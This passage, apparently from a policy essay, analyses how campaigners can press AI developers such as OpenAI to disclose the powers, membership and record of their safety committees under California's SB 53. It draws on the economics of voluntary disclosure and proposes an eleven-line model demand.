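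Ronald Dye proposed a different explanation in 1985, that outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. A company whose committee has no written charter stays silent because it has nothing to publish, and a company with an embarrassing charter can stay silent and be mistaken for one of these. If publishing is free and a share p of companies has no document, the threshold on the same scale is √p / (1 + √p). When a quarter of companies have no document, the weakest third of those that have one can safely stay silent.

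A campaign can weaken this excuse by asking each company whether the document exists. A company without one can say so with little downside, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk management gives outsiders some reason to believe a large developer's answer. A company that refuses to answer can no longer expect people to assume it has nothing to publish.

### Where the model fits AI companies badly

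Dranove and Jin list the assumptions that unravelling needs, and several fail for AI developers.

Anthropic's trust elects directors but cannot stop a launch. OpenAI's committee can, but it has less say over who sits on the company's board. People will rank the strength of the two companies' governance differently depending on which power they think matters more.

The audiences also want different things, whereas everyone in the model prefers higher quality. Proof that a committee can delay a product for six months would please a campaigner but might worry an investor. So even a developer with a strong committee could have a reason to stay silent about it.

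Most importantly, unravelling works only if people treat silence with suspicion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If people rate every silent company at the average of 0.5, a publishing cost of 0.2 keeps the weakest 70 percent silent. A campaign that adds a penalty of 0.1 for silence reduces this only to 60 percent, half the improvement in the earlier example.

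Campaigners can supply some of that feedback by listing the companies that refused and recording what later came out about each. They should also report cases where silence turned out to be innocent. Anthropic's long silence about its trust, for example, proved to be only partly a sign of weakness.

The models also assume that what a company publishes is true and that outsiders can verify it. A signed trust agreement comes close to meeting this condition, but a statement that "our committee has real authority" does not, so a company with weak governance can make it as easily as one with strong governance.

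### Whether mandates displace voluntary disclosure

A law that requires some disclosure can lead companies to volunteer less information. The best evidence comes from financial reporting, where researchers can compare thousands of companies.

Germany requires larger limited-liability companies to publish more detailed accounts than smaller ones. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) found that such rules reduced disclosure by companies outside their scope. After a 2007 reform made the publication rules enforceable in practice, a large credit bureau held 68 percent more accounts from covered companies and 43 percent fewer from uncovered ones. Companies just above the size threshold published about 65 percent more than expected without the stricter rules, while those just below it published 35 percent less. On these figures, when companies just above the threshold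 publish 10 percent more, those just below it publish about 5 percent less.

The expected amounts came from much larger companies, adjusted for how many people looked up their filings, so the percentages depend on that comparison. But the gap was wider in industries where companies do well or badly at the same time. This supports the researchers' explanation that banks and credit bureaus can learn about a small company from its competitors' accounts, and so have less need to ask for its own.

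A developer just below SB 53's revenue threshold could benefit in the same way from larger companies' reports on dangerous capabilities, because similar models tend to have similar risks. But one company's governance reveals little about another's. Nobody can work out from Anthropic's trust agreement who can stop a launch at Mistral, so this kind of displacement should be weaker for most of the ten items.

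Companies that a rule does cover may also volunteer less. Listed companies in the US must report certain important events on Form 8-K. Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, found that companies tended to give investors less voluntary guidance as they filed more of these reports. The link grew stronger after 2004, when regulators expanded the list of events that companies must report. Conversely, Heinle, Samuels and Taylor (2023), in *Disclosure Substitution*, found that companies that redacted details from required filings tended to volunteer more information elsewhere. In their model, a company withholds the details and offers an overall figure, such as an earnings forecast. A campaign that asks for a committee's charter should likewise be ready for the company to offer a favorable overview of its governance instead.

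Britain's quarterly reporting rule is the closest parallel to SB 53 because it was also vague. From 2007, listed companies had to publish quarterly statements, but the regulator asked only for an explanation of important events and a general description of their finances. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that fewer companies then published quarterly sales and earnings figures, though more gave forecasts for the year. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe their "approach", and a developer could come to treat a general description as all it owes the public.

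Most companies in the sample kept reporting quarterly after the British regulator dropped the requirement in 2014. Only 45, or 9 percent, stopped. They lost coverage from financial analysts, which may be one reason so few stopped.

Evidence from sustainability reporting also suggests that starting is the hard part. Kosi and Relard (2023) studied companies preparing for a stricter EU reporting directive. Companies that already had to report improved their reports early, but those not yet covered by law did not start voluntarily. The EU later exempted most of the companies the new directive would have covered. Board Agenda's *Sustainability reporting law may spur voluntary action* (2026) reports business professor Andreas Rasche's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exempted companies might use the standards anyway, led by those with earlier experience. Rasche based this on conversations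 with practitioners, so it is much weaker evidence than the British record.

Campaigners should therefore not expect a developer to start publishing its committee's rules just because a law is on the way. Persuading the developer to publish a modest first report may be more useful than holding out for a perfect one, as long as the report contains specific facts.

### Choices in drafting

Once a demand passes the redundancy test, its wording affects both costs in the model. A well-drafted demand is easy for an honest company to meet, and outsiders can easily tell when a company hasn't answered it.

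Campaigners should ask for the whole text of a founding document or voting rule, because a single clause can cancel the rest, and readers of a summary can't tell if that clause was left out. The company can still redact sensitive passages, as long as it marks and explains each one. A summary is better for a record of decisions, since full minutes may contain test results and legal advice. The demand should specify what each entry must include, such as the month, the committee's request and the outcome, because otherwise the company can write a flattering account.

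When records are too sensitive to publish even with redactions, a campaign can ask for an independent reviewer to read the originals and publish a finding. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a theoretical paper about sellers who can pay for a certificate of quality, suggests keeping the finding simple. In its model, a regulator that wants buyers to learn as much as possible chooses a less precise certificate, because more sellers then get one. A campaign could similarly ask the reviewer to answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether management ever released a model against the committee's wishes. More companies might accept that than a detailed report.

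The choice of reviewer needs its own rules. Dranove and Jin describe how sellers can approach several certifiers and publish only the best result, which biases the published ratings even if every certifier is honest. The company should therefore name its reviewer before the work starts and promise to publish the finding whatever it is. Declaring a conflict of interest is not enough, because research Dranove and Jin cite suggests people still trust a conflicted adviser too much.

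A one-off disclosure suits a document that rarely changes, provided that the company also promises to publish amendments. The demand should list which amendments the company must publish, because a promise to publish only "material" ones, a term SB 53 doesn't define, would let the company decide which qualify. Campaigns should ask for yearly figures on decisions, staff and budgets. After the first year, everyone knows that the company has these figures, so it can no longer benefit from doubt about whether they exist, as it could in Dye's model. A company with good figures this year may still refuse because it fears having to publish worse ones later. Asking for three years of reports instead of a permanent commitment could reduce that worry.

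Every demand needs a deadline, because without one a company can say for years that it is still considering the request. A month is enough to publish an existing document, while an outside review may need three to six months. Campaigners should say in advance that they will count a missed deadline as a refusal.

Campaigns should also publish the test they will use to judge a company's answer. In a good test, two people from outside the campaign read the answer separately and write down, for example, who can dissolve the committee and by what vote. If they write down the same thing and can both point to the clause that supports it, the company has met that part of the demand.

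### Using the frontier AI framework

A campaign can ask a company to put its answer in its frontier AI framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. This helps if the answer is a promise the company could break, such as publishing the committee's record every January. It adds little if the answer is a plain fact, such as a list of the committee's members, which could be false but gives the company nothing to follow.

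Even for promises, the legal position is uncertain. The duty in Public.law's text applies to a framework that describes ten topics, and a company might argue that anything else in the document is a voluntary extra. The better reading is that the company must follow the whole framework it chose to publish, but SB 53 does not settle the point. A campaign can reduce the risk by linking its sentence to one of the ten topics. For OpenAI, it could propose this wording under internal governance:

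"To ensure implementation of this framework, the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of any model. OpenAI will not release a model while the committee's halt is in force."

OpenAI has already accepted the committee's power to halt a release, so this asks for no structural change.

The main objection is that companies tend to write vaguely when a document binds them. OpenAI's lawyers might replace the proposed wording in the framework with "the committee provides oversight of releases as appropriate". That sentence would promise almost nothing, but OpenAI could say it had agreed to the campaign's request. The fall in British companies' quarterly figures gives this objection some support, as does the way AI developers have kept precise promises in their voluntary policies.

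A campaign can limit this risk by asking for only one or two promises in the framework, supplying the exact words, and asking the company to put everything else on a separate web page. If the company will accept only vague wording in the framework, the precise promise should go in its voluntary policy, where outsiders can at least see whether the company keeps it.

### Redrafting "be transparent about your safety board"

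OpenAI could answer this demand with a blog post. It has a company board, a nonprofit board, a Safety and Security Committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the demand could refer to any of them. The demand also does not specify which facts OpenAI should publish or when.

The version below covers the Safety and Security Committee. Every item requested, apart from the outside review in line 10, already exists or would be easy for OpenAI to compile.

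| Line | What OpenAI should do | What the line is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 31 March 2027, publish the answers to lines 2 to 9 on one public web page about the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. | Fixes the body, the place and the date |
| 2 | Publish the full September 2024 board resolution on the committee's powers, any charter, and every document that defines or changes those powers. If one does not exist, say so. | Item 1, founding document |
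| 3 | Publish any written definition of the "safety and security" decisions that need the committee's approval, or confirm that there is none. | Item 4, decisions |
| 4 | Quote the rules on who appoints and dismisses members, and on who can overrule the committee, change its powers or dissolve it, with the vote required. | Items 2 and 6, membership and override |
| 5 | List each member's financial interests above $10,000 in OpenAI and its suppliers, customers and competitors, in broad value bands. Include interests held through a spouse or trust. | Item 3, financial ties |
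| 6 | Publish the rule on which incidents and test results management must report to the committee, and how quickly. | Item 5, information |
| 7 | Give the number of people who worked mainly for the committee at the end of 2026, their employer, and the committee's spending that year. | Item 7, staff and budget |
| 8 | List every request by the committee in 2026 to delay, change or stop a release, formal or informal, with the month and outcome. Write "none" if there were none. | Item 8, record |
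| 9 | Explain how employees can reach the committee without going through management, or confirm that they cannot. | Item 9, employees' access |
| 10 | By 30 June 2027, publish the finding of a named reviewer with no other business with OpenAI on whether the answers to lines 2 to 9 are accurate and complete. | Item 10, outside verification |
| 11 | Publish changes to the answers to lines 2 to 6 and line 9 within 30 days, and new figures for lines 7 and 8 every year until 2029. | Keeps the answers current |

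The value bands in line 5 partly protect the members' privacy, and line 8 lets OpenAI leave out the names of unreleased models. Both make the demand easier to meet without hiding the most important facts.

Eleven lines are too many for a slogan or headline. A campaign with room for only one should choose line 2, because the resolution and related documents probably cover much of line 4 as well. Line 8 should come second, since it is about how the committee has behaved.

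Campaigners can use the same structure for other developers by changing line 2. For Google DeepMind, for example, they should use that line to ask for the terms of reference of the Launch Review forum. If the company replies that none exist, campaigners will still have learned that a body approving the release of advanced models has no written rules.

### How a company could meet the letter of the demand

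OpenAI could meet every demand above and still leave outsiders with a false impression. Careful wording can prevent this in some cases but not all.

- Moving the decision. The company could publish everything about the committee while a group of executives settles each launch before the committee meets. Campaigners can ask who first approved each release and when the committee received the papers.
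- Keeping thinner records. A committee that expects to publish its requests may raise them by phone or describe them as questions. Dranove and Jin discuss a similar effect, in which a drug company that has to publish all its findings runs fewer studies of side effects. Line 8 includes informal requests, but someone still has to write them down.
- Assigning staff on paper. Ten employees might work "mainly" for the committee while the head of a product team decides their pay. The reviewer should check who evaluates and promotes them.
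- Limiting the review. If OpenAI chooses the files, the reviewer can confirm only that those files match the web page. The word "complete" in line 10 helps only if the reviewer can search for others and interview committee members.
- Improving only what people count. A company might hire more committee staff because line 7 measures them, while giving the committee less time to examine each model. Comparing the answers over several years, and asking former members about their experience, may reveal this.

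The first two are the hardest to prevent. A company can move its real decisions out of any body that outsiders watch, so campaigners should check its answers against court testimony and accounts from former employees.

### When to ask for a change in the law

A campaign aimed at a company works only if pressure can make staying silent worse for the company than publishing. In the last row of the earlier table, publishing is so much worse than silence that every company stays silent, and slightly more pressure would not change that. A developer with few customers who care about governance, or one that has ignored outside surveys for years, may be in that position. In that case, legislation is the better thing to ask for.

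A law also has an advantage when companies hold back for fear of being criticized as the first to publish a weak rule. If every developer must publish on the same day, none has to go first, and outsiders can compare the answers. A law can also require a company to keep records it does not already keep, such as dated minutes of every objection to a launch.

Evidence from sustainability reporting suggests that the gains from mandatory disclosure are largest where voluntary disclosure is worst. The European Accounting Association's *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?* reports that investors reacted more positively to new mandatory standards at companies whose earlier reports were poor. These reactions reflect investors' expectations, and the reports may have improved less than investors hoped.

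A badly written disclosure law can achieve very little. Michael Erkens, who co-wrote a study of an earlier EU directive, says in Nyenrode Business University's *Mandating company reporting won't enhance transparency* that the directive's flexibility and lack of enforcement made it ineffective for companies with weak incentives to disclose anything meaningful. His co-author Ries Breijer calls for strict requirements and strict enforcement. Dranove and Jin caution, based on economic theory, that if companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing all of them to publish can cost society more than it gains. That is a good reason not to require detailed minutes by law, but it hardly applies to a voting rule, which costs almost nothing to post online.

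Anyone proposing an amendment to SB 53 or a rule under New York's RAISE Act should therefore ask for a few specific facts and avoid the word "approach". One sentence could cover the most important ones: "A large frontier developer shall publish the name of every person or body whose approval it requires before deploying a frontier model, and of every person or body that can override a refusal." Any company could answer this, whatever its structure, and an attorney general could easily tell if it had not.

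Such a sentence could take years to become law and might lose its force in the process, as SB 53's audit requirement did. In the meantime, campaigners can ask each developer the same question. Any answers would give legislators examples of what a company can publish without harm, and any refusals would help show why a law is necessary.
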